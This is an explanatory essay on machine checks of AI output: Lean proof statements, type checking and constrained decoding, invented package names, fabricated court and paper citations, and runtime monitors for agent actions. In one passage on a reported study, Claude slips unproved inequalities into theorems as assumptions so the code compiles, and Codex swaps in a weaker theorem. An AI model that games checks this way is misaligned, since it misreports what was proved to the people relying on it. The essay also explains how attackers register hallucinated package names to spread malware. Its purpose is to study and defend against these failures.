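Buzzard gives a two-line Lean definition of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance but is false: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* is different from *c*^*n*. It fails because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The definition still compiles because a statement can be well formed without being true.

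In this case the kernel gives some protection, because nobody can prove a false statement. Adding a contradictory condition is more dangerous. Suppose the author correctly requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive, but accidentally adds that *a* × *b* × *c* = 0. No numbers satisfy both conditions, so the theorem is vacuously true and has a one-line proof that every kernel would accept.

A mathematician who knows Lean can spot either mistake in a two-line statement. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to read. It is a few lines long, but its file draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code in over 900 other files. Around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, including those of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have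 checked those definitions carefully. He considers Axiom's coded proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

The reasoning is sensible for a faulty definition that leaves a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and no proof would exist. But a proof could still exist if a faulty definition let extra groups onto the list, since that would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove. Axiom's agents followed the original proof's route, which makes a gross error of this kind unlikely, but a person still has to read the definitions to rule it out.

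Fermat's Last Theorem had an advantage here because Mathlib already contained everything the statement needed, and Mathlib's contributors check definitions carefully. But Mathlib lacks much of modern mathematics. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

Sometimes the theorem stated in Lean is different from the one in the paper. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of the 290, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary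 from the same paper. A reader who saw the paper and a successful check could easily assume that the check covered the conjecture.

OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This fits the view that formalisation prevents such errors, but it isn't strong evidence, because three papers picked at random from the 722 would all fall outside the 290 with Lean code about a fifth of the time.

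Artificial Wasteland found the same kind of gap in its own work. All 26 of its files passed six kernel checks, but thirteen statements on its pages claimed more than the files prove. Language models found these overstatements, so software can help with the first question too. Unlike the kernels, however, the models had to work out what each sentence meant, and they may have missed some mismatches.

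An AI system can also change the statement it is supposed to prove while working on the proof. In *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026), Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues gave Claude and OpenAI's Codex written proofs about numerical methods to translate into Lean. Without explicit warnings, Claude tried only to produce code that compiled. It wrote inequalities that it should have proved into the theorem as assumptions. The researchers then told the systems that an honest `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, was better than a dishonest theorem, and the results improved.

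The warning didn't remove the problem entirely. Codex first replaced a theorem about functions of several variables with the version for one variable, and the researchers had to remind it of the instruction. They found that the systems were good at filling in proofs once a person had fixed the definitions and statements, but unreliable at choosing those themselves. Experts had to judge whether a theorem still meant the same as the original, because that takes mathematical understanding, which the kernel lacks.

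### The prose proof beside the code

Checking a theorem may not check the argument in the paper that usually accompanies it, though readers may assume it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the expression equals 1. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

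Lean correctly accepted the new proof, but the original argument was still wrong. Bastounis and colleagues trace the problem to how such systems work. The model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, using the written proof only as a guide. Nothing tests whether the code follows the original reasoning, and if that reasoning is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

The main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions under a smooth outside force can blow up in a finite time, and published a paper with Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of one function using four more derivatives of another, while the corresponding theorem in Lean needs five. For a second bound, the paper and the code differ in result and method.

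These differences don't affect the main theorem, because the Lean proof uses its own version of each bound instead of the paper's. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly as of early December 2026.

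They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program will ever finish (the halting problem), which no program can do in every case. Their result concerns the worst texts anyone could write, where working out what a sentence means may require solving an arbitrarily hard problem, so it gives little indication of how often translation fails on ordinary papers. Comparing a paper with its code is slow but possible. When asked to look for discrepancies in that lemma, GPT-6 Astra pointed out the difference between four and five derivatives in under four minutes.

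Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the code once a competent person has read the statement. Mathematicians usually want more. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results checked in Lean but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the argument himself. For that, he would study the paper, and anyone who wants to use the paper's four-derivative bound elsewhere will have to check it separately.

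## Errors in program code found without knowing what the program is for

Unlike a formal proof, which comes with an exact statement of what it proves, most programs come only with a request in ordinary language, which a compiler can't compare with the code. Software can still reject many faulty programs, because some faults don't depend on what the program is for.

Suppose someone asks a language model for a function that finds the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the numbers are in order, and here the person wants the higher of the two middle values if the list has an even length. In this made-up example, the model answers in Python:

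```
import made_up_stats

def median(values: list[float]) -> float:
    middle: int = len(values) / 2
    return made_up_stats.sort(values)[middle
```

The code halves the list's length to find the middle position, sorts the list with a function from an add-on package, and returns the number at that position. It contains several errors, and different checks find them.

### Grammar and types

A parser works out the structure of code and reports an error if, for example, a square bracket is never closed. Language models rarely make syntax errors like this. In *CodeEval* (2026), syntax errors in model-written Python were about a seventh as common as runtime and logic errors.

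Once the bracket is fixed, a type checker can test whether each operation in the code receives a type of value it can use, such as a whole number or a piece of text. The code declares `middle` as a whole number (`int`), but a single slash in Python always produces a decimal, so 3 / 2 gives 1.5. The checker reports the mismatch without running the code. Replacing `/` with `//`, which rounds down, fixes it.

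Type checking finds far more errors than parsing does. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) studied model-written TypeScript, a version of the web language JavaScript with types added. About 94% of the errors that stopped programs from compiling were type errors, and 6% were syntax errors.

A compiler catches more errors when the language forbids more. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected 52,669 programs that seven models had written and that failed to compile. The models had attempted the same contest problems in four languages, but 44% of the failures were in Rust, which has the strictest rules of the four. Many of the mistakes were basic, such as undeclared variables and missing imports. Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, because classifying those errors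 requires reasoning about the program's purpose.

Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, measured how many bugs a type checker would have caught in real projects. They sampled 400 bugs that JavaScript programmers had made public and later fixed, went back to the code just before each fix, added types to it, and ran two type checkers, TypeScript and Facebook's Flow. Each detected 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 18.5%. An example of the kind of bug they caught is adding 3 to "0", which produces "30" because JavaScript treats both as text.

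The annotators had seen each fix, so they knew where to add types. A programmer who doesn't know where the bug is might therefore catch fewer than 15%, though a team that used types throughout would already have most of those types. Gao and colleagues think the figure understates the benefit, because a type checker also catches errors before anyone publishes the code. Of the bugs that neither checker could detect, 78% were failures to implement the specification.

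Stricter rules made a large difference here too. TypeScript 2.0, released during the study, added an option that forces programmers to say where a value may be missing. It detected 22 bugs that version 1.8 could not.

Compilers catch a similar share of the errors in code written by language models. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 159 small programming problems in TypeScript. At the least random setting, 98.1% of Qwen-2.5-32B's programs compiled and 82.3% passed all the tests. So 17.7% of its programs were wrong, and the compiler rejected 1.9%, which is 11% of the wrong ones. The same calculation gives between 6% and 18% for the other five models.

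A type checker that catches 15% of bugs does not necessarily leave a project with fewer bugs. In a 2022 comparison of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, also titled *To Type or Not to Type*, bug fixes made up 20.6% of changes in TypeScript projects and 12.6% in JavaScript projects. This is weak evidence against type checking, since the teams chose their own language and a team that fixes more bugs may be looking harder for them.

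### Preventing errors while the model writes

Constrained decoding applies a check during writing instead of afterwards. For each token (word or piece of a word) that the model adds, the method of Mündler and colleagues works like this:

1. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one.
2. A checker tests whether the text so far, with this token added, could still be the start of a valid program.
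3. If it could not, the software sets the token's probability to zero and draws again.
4. If it could, the software adds the token and moves on.

An ordinary compiler can't do the second step because it rejects almost every half-written program, so Mündler and colleagues built a checker that searches for a way to finish the code with the right types. In one example, a model had written `parseInt(num`, where `parseInt` expects text and `num` is a number. Without the checker, the model continued with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. When the checker blocked that, the model wrote `.toString()`, which turns the number into text.

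The method reduced compile errors by 75% and 52% on two sets of programming problems. But when models wrote code from a description, the share of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5% in relative terms. For Qwen-2.5-32B on one set, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. Most wrong programs compiled even without the method, so it could improve little.

Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the constraint made code worse. Qwen's success rate on the 159 problems was 72.3% with the constraint and 82.3% without it. The checker covers only part of TypeScript, so it rejects some valid code, such as a function that refers to another one defined further down. When the model starts to write code like this, the checker blocks it and pushes the model towards code it would otherwise rarely write. Sometimes the model never recovers and keeps generating code until it runs out of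 time.

The two results are compatible because the constraint was used differently. Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without help and used the constraint only to rewrite the others, which avoided most of the false alarms. Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program. A false alarm on a finished program only means that someone has to check it again, but a false alarm during writing changes the program. In a separate experiment with grammar rules, Biagiola and colleagues found that a checker that accepted every valid program improved correctness by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one. Checkers that rejected some valid programs reduced correctness by up to 97%.

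### Data in the right format

Companies also use language models to turn documents such as invoices and medical records into data for other software. The usual format is JSON, which stores values under labels, as in `{"name": "Ana", "age": 34}`. A schema lists the required labels and the type of each value, and can set a range, such as 0 to 130 for an age. Schema validation rejects a record with no age, an age of "thirty-four" or an age of 340, but it accepts an age of 43 where the document has 34.

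Constrained decoding works well for output that must follow a schema, because a schema is much simpler than a programming language and a checker can check every rule in it. Even without constrained decoding, models now rarely break the schema. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met the schema 99.3% of the time, but every value was correct in only 46.9% of its answers. Schema validation therefore caught about 1% of its wrong answers.

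Some of the other 99% were hardly wrong, because Singh and colleagues required an exact match and counted "United States" as an error where the expected value was "American". But in another of their examples, a model listed someone's occupations as "American country music artist" and "composer" when the source supported only "country music artist" and "composer". A schema that asks for a list of text values accepts both versions. The best model did worse on longer texts, getting 83.0% of individual values right on short texts and 23.7% on transcripts of meetings.

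### Packages that do not exist

The median function still imports `made_up_stats`. Programmers share code as packages, which they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes invent package names, but a checker can look up each name in the registry without knowing what the package is supposed to do.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in their answers were invented. In the original experiment, on 16 older models, the averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model in Churilov's test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, similar to the other four.

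Many invented package names recur. The original researchers took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the questions and never came back for 39%. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, and 54 of them differed by a single character from the name of a real package.

Attackers can register a package name that models repeatedly invent and fill the package with malicious code. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Bar Lanyado noticed models kept recommending a nonexistent package called `huggingface-cli`, and published a harmless one under that name. It had 30,000 downloads in three months. Once someone has registered an invented name, the registry check no longer catches the error.

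Churilov's figures suggest that it is still uncommon for invented package names to be registered. Within about six months, 25 of 2,282 had been, at least one of them with malware. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. A plain lookup also misses harmless lookalikes. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, added a second check that judges a package by its name and registry details. Half of the names it flagged would have passed a plain lookup because they were already on PyPI, including `pil`, which resembles the name of a well-known image library.

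Looking up names in the registry also causes false alarms, because the name in an import statement need not match the package's name in the registry. Python programmers write `import yaml` to use a package called PyYAML. In an earlier version of the study, Churilov counted 1,394 invented names in answers by Claude Haiku 4.5, including repeats. Of these, 189 were correct import statements whose names differed from the registry's, and another 51 belonged to packages that already existed but were missing from an outdated list. Modules that come with the language, such as Python's `math`, are not in the registry at all. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that treating them as invented had inflated the measured rates for small models by up to 9.4 percentage points.

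*PackMonitor* (2026) proposes constrained decoding, which could in principle stop a model from generating package names that aren't in the registry. The registry list would need the same corrections, and the model could still choose a package that is malicious or unsuitable for the task.

### Crashes

After an error message about the missing package, the model deletes the import and the call that used it:

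```
def median(values: list[float]) -> float:
    middle: int = len(values) // 2
    return values[middle]
```

A crash test runs the code on many inputs and records whether it stops with an error. The tester needs inputs but not the right answers, so a program can generate thousands of inputs at random. For example, a function that returns a number from a list can crash when the list is empty, because there is no number to return. Nogueira and colleagues found 34,057 model-written programs that compiled and then failed while running, for instance by reading past the end of a list or running out of memory.

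A crash test finds only errors that its inputs trigger and that the language treats as errors. Python stops at `3 + "0"`, while JavaScript carries on with "30". A crash test can also raise false alarms. An empty list has no median, so the person may have wanted the function to stop with an error, and somebody has to decide whether the crash is a mistake. Here the model changes the function to return `None`, Python's value for "nothing", which removes the crash.

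### Rules inferred from the code itself

Each check so far relies on a rule or list written beforehand, but large programs also follow many unwritten local rules. Engler, Chen and colleagues introduced a way to infer such rules from the code and find the places that break them in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001). They tried it on Linux and OpenBSD, two free operating systems.

Some errors show up as contradictions. The following is a simplified piece of a Linux device driver:

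```
if (card == NULL)
    printk("capidrv-%d: ...", card->contrnr);
```

`card` is a pointer, a variable that holds the address of some data, and `NULL` means that it points to nothing. The first line tests whether `card` is null. If it is, the second line tries to print an error message that includes a number stored at the address, which crashes the system because there is no address. The second line is therefore wrong if `card` can ever be null, and otherwise the test is unnecessary. A checker can tell that one of the two lines must be wrong without finding out whether `card` is ever null.

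Other errors are exceptions to a pattern in the code. Code that locks some data, so that no other part of the system can change it, normally has to unlock it afterwards. A checker with no information about locks can still count how often a call to `spin_lock` is followed by a call to `spin_unlock`. If this happens in 999 cases out of 1,000, the remaining case is probably an error. If two calls occur together only once or twice, the pairing may be a coincidence.

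To put the most suspicious cases first, Engler and colleagues gave each possible rule a score. If a rule could have applied *n* times and held *e* times, the score is

*z* = (*e*/*n* − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*).

Each rule's score measures how far its success rate lies above 90%, in units of the variation expected by chance. A rule that held 9 times out of 10 scores 0, one that held 99 times out of 100 scores 3, and one that held 999 times out of 1,000 scores 10.4. The researchers checked the exceptions to the highest-scoring rules first and stopped when too many of them turned out to be false alarms.

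| What the checker looked for | System | Real errors | False alarms | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a pointer just found to be null | Linux | 79 | 26 | 75% |
| Test for null after the pointer's use | Linux | 102 | 4 | 96% |
| Pointless repeated test for null | Linux | 24 | 10 | 71% |
| Unsafe use of an address supplied by a user's program | Both | 30 | 19 | 61% |
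| Missing check for whether a call failed | Both | 195 | 37 | 84% |
| Missing second call of a pair | Linux | 23 | 11 | 68% |

These are good results for checkers that needed so little knowledge of the two systems, and many of the reports led to fixes. The researchers were not Linux or OpenBSD developers, so they may have misjudged some alarms. The table can't include a detection rate because nobody knows how many errors the checkers missed.

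One alarm led the researchers to a kind of error they hadn't thought of. A Linux function called `seg_alloc` signalled failure by returning an error code disguised as an address, and code that called it needed a special test to recognise this. The checker flagged a correct use of this test because code elsewhere wrongly tested for null instead. If `seg_alloc` failed in that other code, the system would treat the error code as a real address and overwrite whatever was stored there. The inconsistency showed that something was wrong, but a person had to work out which test was wrong.

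The checker's competence came partly from the researchers, who wrote templates such as "*a* must be followed by *b*", and partly from the thousands of programmers who had usually followed the rules. The statistical method fails when most programmers make the same mistake. Language models can also share mistakes, as when all five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names.

### A function that passes every check

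After all the repairs, the median function looks like this:

```
def median(values: list[float]) -> float | None:
    if not values:
        return None
    middle: int = len(values) // 2
    return values[middle]
```

A program is meant to return the median of a list of numbers. It parses, its types match, it imports nothing, and it doesn't crash on any list of numbers. Its result is always one of the numbers in the list, so it also passes a range check. No line contradicts another. But for the list 9, 1, 5, it returns 1 instead of the median, 5.

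The model deleted the call to the invented package, which satisfied the registry check but broke the program, because the function no longer sorts the list. The function still gives the right answer for 1, 5, 9, so a test on a list that is already in order would miss the error. Shuffling the list and running the function again would expose the error, but only to a tester who knows that the order of the list shouldn't matter.

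## Citations of court cases and papers that do not exist

Looking up names in a register exposes many invented software packages, and it works on references too. In 2023 two New York lawyers opposing an airline's motion to dismiss a passenger's injury claim cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about material invented by AI.

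One of the invented decisions was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from a federal appeals court. Someone who knew nothing about airline law could have searched for it and found no such case.

### How an existence check works

An existence check on a reference has four steps:

1. Extract the reference from the document and split it into parts. A case has party names, a court, a year and a place in the printed law reports. A paper has a title, authors, a year and a journal or conference, and often a DOI, a permanent identifying code.
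2. Search one or more databases for those parts.
3. Compare the closest record with the reference.
4. Accept the reference if the two agree. Otherwise, flag it for a person to look at.

A search often returns something even when the cited case doesn't exist, so a lot depends on comparing the result with the citation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a real case called *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*. Its name starts like the invented case's, but the defendant, court and year (2008) are different, so a checker should not accept it as a match.

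When checking papers, the checker has to tolerate small differences in titles, because authors mistype them and software misreads them. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) uses the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one title into the other. If the distance is *d* and the longer title has *L* characters, the similarity is 1 − *d*/*L*. "Attention is all you need", the title of a famous paper on language models, is four characters away from "Attention is not all you need", which has 29 characters. Their similarity is 0.86, below the minimum of 0.9 for a match, so they count as different titles.

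A checker has to compare a citation's other details as well as its title, because a false citation can carry a real title. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) found a paper that cites "Conversing with Copilot", a real article from 2023, but gives the wrong year and names three people who didn't write it.

The checker doesn't need to know law or science, but it will repeat any mistakes in the databases it uses. The judge in the airline case attached the text of *Varghese* to the published ruling as a warning, and Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, included the full text of the fake case. They removed it within a few days, according to UNC Law Library. Sakai and colleagues note that entries in Google Scholar may also be invented.

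### Invented cases in court

Charlotin's database grew from about 712 cases in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

Charlotin includes a case if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI, and leaves out accusations that no court endorsed. The database isn't meant to cover every fake citation or every use of AI. It counts decisions, so the airline case is one entry even though it lists ten invented cases. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. A case can enter the database only after someone has noticed the problem and a court has written about it.

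The quarterly totals fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly attributes the decline to better models and tools, but part of it may disappear as he finds more decisions. The database has grown by about 1,620 cases since late December, while the quarterly totals for 2026 add up to only 1,390. More than 200 of the additions therefore seem to be older cases he found late.

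It's also unclear how much the models had improved by the start of that period. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The hallucination rate fell substantially between GPT-3.5 and the early GPT-4o models but rose again to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, though later models may do better.

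### Invented papers in research

Sakai and colleagues used software to extract 741,656 references, too many to check by hand, from 17,842 papers from three leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. They kept the references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, a site where scientists post papers, and searched for the titles in four databases. For 4,104 references, in 2,950 papers, they found no title similar enough to count as a match.

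They then went through the 2,950 papers by hand. They counted a reference as invented if they couldn't find the work, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details were wrong. Once they confirmed one invented reference in a paper, they moved on to the next. They confirmed invented references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The 2025 figure is 2.6% of that year's papers.

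The true number is probably higher, because the researchers looked up only references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv. References with real titles but invented authors also passed the title search, and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

Nine out of ten flagged papers were false alarms, often because software had misread a title. Such errors rarely happen several times in one paper. Only 5% of the papers with a single flagged reference contained an invented one, compared with 77% of those with four or more. Checking only the 77 papers with four or more flagged references would save nearly all the work, but it would find only 59 of the 295 papers with invented references.

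Denny and colleagues, whose paper is due to appear at a conference in February 2027, searched 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021 and flagged 464 as suspicious. In 225 of these, the title matched a real paper but the authors didn't. The other 239 were attributed to a computing education journal or conference, but the researchers' software couldn't find their titles. After repeated manual searches, the researchers confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026.

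Thirteen of the 30 bad references were completely invented. The other 17 combined a real title with at least some invented author names, so a check that compared only titles would have accepted them.

Comparing author names also creates false alarms. Denny and colleagues looked closely at 828 references whose authors seemed wrong and found that 229 were correct in the paper itself but garbled in the publisher's records. One record listed "Chesñevar" as "Ches nevar".

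*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimates, without confirming each case, that 146,932 invented citations appeared in 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) explains that the study measures how many titles were missing from the databases before language models became common, and treats the later increase as hallucinations. Real works that the databases don't list therefore don't inflate the estimate, as long as their share stays the same.

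Badalova and Mayr also summarise an audit in *The Lancet* that used a much stricter definition, counting a reference as fabricated only if its identifying number led to a different work and its title was missing from the major databases. For biomedical papers published in 2025, it found at least one fabricated reference in one paper out of 458. Yin's rate for the same archive is 0.27% of references, which is one invented reference for every seven or eight papers at about 50 references per paper.

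The gap is large, but the *Lancet* audit misses invented references that have no identifying number, which lowers its count, while Yin's estimate could be too high because it would include the effect of anything else that made titles harder to find after 2023. Both found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

### How well the detection tools work

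In July 2026 Badalova and Mayr tested five automatic reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked each reference by hand and found 33 bad and 71 good.

| Tool | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% (32 of 33) | 51% (36 of 71) |
| CheckIfExist | 94% (31 of 33) | 48% (34 of 71) |
| Hallucinator | 88% (29 of 33) | 39% (28 of 71) |
| HalRef | 73% (24 of 33) | 75% (53 of 71) |
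| HalluCiteChecker | 55% (18 of 33) | 28% (20 of 71) |

HalRef flagged good references slightly more often than bad ones. This may be partly because it is designed for papers in the layout of the computational linguistics conferences. If 2% of references were bad, the rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic, fewer than one in 20 of any tool's flags would be correct.

These percentages are rough because the test was small and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document. The bad references also included real works with a wrong DOI or venue, so the detection rates are not for invented works alone.

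Badalova and Mayr trace the errors to a few weaknesses the tools share, including faulty extraction from PDF files. If the software garbles a title, the tool can't find the real paper, and if it skips a reference, that reference goes unchecked. Sakai and colleagues found that a popular extraction program sometimes returned only about 10 of a paper's 50 references when the list ran over several pages.

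Incomplete database records also cause errors. When a record lacks some authors, a strict tool flags a correct reference, while a lenient one may accept a reference with invented names. Limited coverage mostly causes false alarms, because a real book or report missing from the database looks invented.

Legal databases also have gaps. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection. Liu and colleagues warn that free collections are incomplete, that many opinions are available only from paid services, and that some aren't available even there. A self-represented person who can't find a case may lack access to it.

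### Real sources that do not support the claim

An existence check accepts any real source, even if the author misrepresents what it says. In January 2026, the defendants in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, a dispute over legal fees in the Delaware Court of Chancery, told the court that the other side's brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and hallucinated legal propositions. The next day, the lawyer responsible admitted using an AI tool without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The lawyer insisted that the cases were real.

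Removing the quotation marks made the errors harder to catch. A program that has the text of an opinion can search it for a quotation without understanding either. Without quotation marks, the same words are a description, and someone has to read the opinion to decide whether that description is fair.

A checker can also search a cited page for the numbers in a claim. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) reports on an audit of 1,826 citations that Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave for facts about technology companies. The audit found that 34.7% led to pages that wouldn't open or contained none of the figures cited. Because this includes dead links, the share of working pages that failed to support a claim must be lower. But a page can contain the right number and use it for something else, so a search can miss some unsupported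 claims.

UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools. These tools search for real documents before a language model writes the answer, which makes invented cases less likely, but the model can still misdescribe them. The tools have changed since, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. More recent research by the legal AI company Harvey, which Hicks summarises, found that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside.

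Published counts probably understate how often real sources are misrepresented. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common error in over 400 court incidents, with misrepresented precedents also frequent. But misrepresented precedents are harder to find, because a checker has to read the case, whereas anyone can expose a fabricated citation with a search. In the airline case, Charlotin lists seven misrepresented cases alongside the ten invented ones. People also misrepresented sources before they had language models. Denny and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis showing that computing education researchers didn't always report their sources' conclusions accurately.

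### Why checking support takes knowledge

Suppose a brief claims that passengers can report lost luggage up to 60 days after a flight, and cites a real case. The opinion may contain almost exactly those words, but as the passenger's argument, which the court then rejects, or in a dissent, written by a judge who disagreed with the outcome. A text search would find the words either way. To catch the error, the checker needs to know how a judgment is organised and which parts of it count as law.

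Scientific claims can be just as hard to check. An author might write that one drug works better than another and cite a trial that tested both against a placebo. Both drugs appear in the paper, and the first may have the larger effect, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A reader who doesn't know some statistics would probably accept the citation.

Experts can sometimes turn such a question into a lookup. A citator is an index that shows whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision, so its users don't have to read the later cases. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, is building a free citator and testing it against examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare. But an index can't list in advance every claim that a case does or doesn't support.

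Language models can do some of this reading. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes a test based on federal appeal briefs from before 2022, when AI-written text was still unlikely. The researchers inserted errors into excerpts and added some older model-written summaries of cases. When they invented a citation or changed a case name, they did so throughout the brief, so that a model couldn't find the error by comparing two mentions of the same case. Liu and colleagues report how many errors OpenAI's GPT-5 caught when it could search legal databases and the web:

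| Error | What the checker needs | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A list of cases | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | A list of cases | 97.1% |
| The quotation isn't in the opinion | The opinion's text | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | The text with official page numbers | 18.2% |
| The case doesn't support the claim | The text and an understanding of it | 84.0% |

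The figure for page numbers is low because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. Across all error types, GPT-5 caught 82.8% of errors with the search tools, nearly 20 percentage points more than without them.

The 84% for unsupported claims is a good result, because a database lookup can't catch them at all. It may not carry over to real briefs, where misleading descriptions can be subtler than the ones researchers insert on purpose. About a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong, which is probably a higher share than in the filings a court receives. GPT-5 was released in 2025, and newer models may catch more.

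The model also found more than ten mistakes that the researchers hadn't inserted. In one brief, a lawyer had cited volume 216 of the law reports for a case that is in volume 276.

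## Monitors that watch the sequence of an agent's actions

The order of events matters when checking a program's actions, unlike when checking the citations in a finished document. For example, an agent that books flights is supposed to pay for tickets, but paying before the customer has confirmed the booking is a mistake. Runtime verification catches this kind of mistake with a monitor, a program that reads the events of a running system one by one and compares them with a rule. The monitor doesn't require any information about how the system chooses its actions.

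Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, define three verdicts that a monitor can give after each event:

- **Violated:** however the log continues, it will break the rule.
- **Satisfied:** however the log continues, it will obey the rule.
- **Not yet known:** some continuations would obey the rule and others would break it.

The first two verdicts are final, because they already take every possible future into account.

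### A monitor with two states

Temporal logic adds words about time, such as "always" and "eventually", to ordinary logic. In temporal logic, "no payment before the customer confirms" becomes

*always* (pay → *once* confirm).

The arrow means "implies", and "once" means "at some earlier point in the log". The formula therefore requires an earlier confirmation for every payment.

A monitor for this rule needs only two states, "waiting" and "confirmed". It starts in "waiting" and moves to "confirmed" when the customer confirms. If a payment arrives while it is still waiting, it raises an alarm and stops. Here is a short log on which that happens:

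| Event | State when the event arrives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for a flight to Oslo on 3 May | waiting | not yet known |
| Agent searches for flights | waiting | not yet known |
| Agent pays for a flight | waiting | violated (alarm) |
| Customer confirms | stopped | violated |

The late confirmation doesn't help, because the payment came first. If the last two events had been swapped, the verdict would have changed to "satisfied" at the confirmation, since no later payment could then break the rule.

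That is also a weakness of the rule. After one confirmation, the agent could pay for ten other flights without an alarm. A stricter version requires, for every flight *f*, that

*always* (pay(*f*) → *once* confirm(*f*)).

The monitor now has to keep a list of confirmed flights, but it still doesn't need to know anything about flying or whether the price is reasonable. The person who wrote the rule supplied the relevant knowledge that customers should agree to a purchase before paying.

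### Rules that no log can settle

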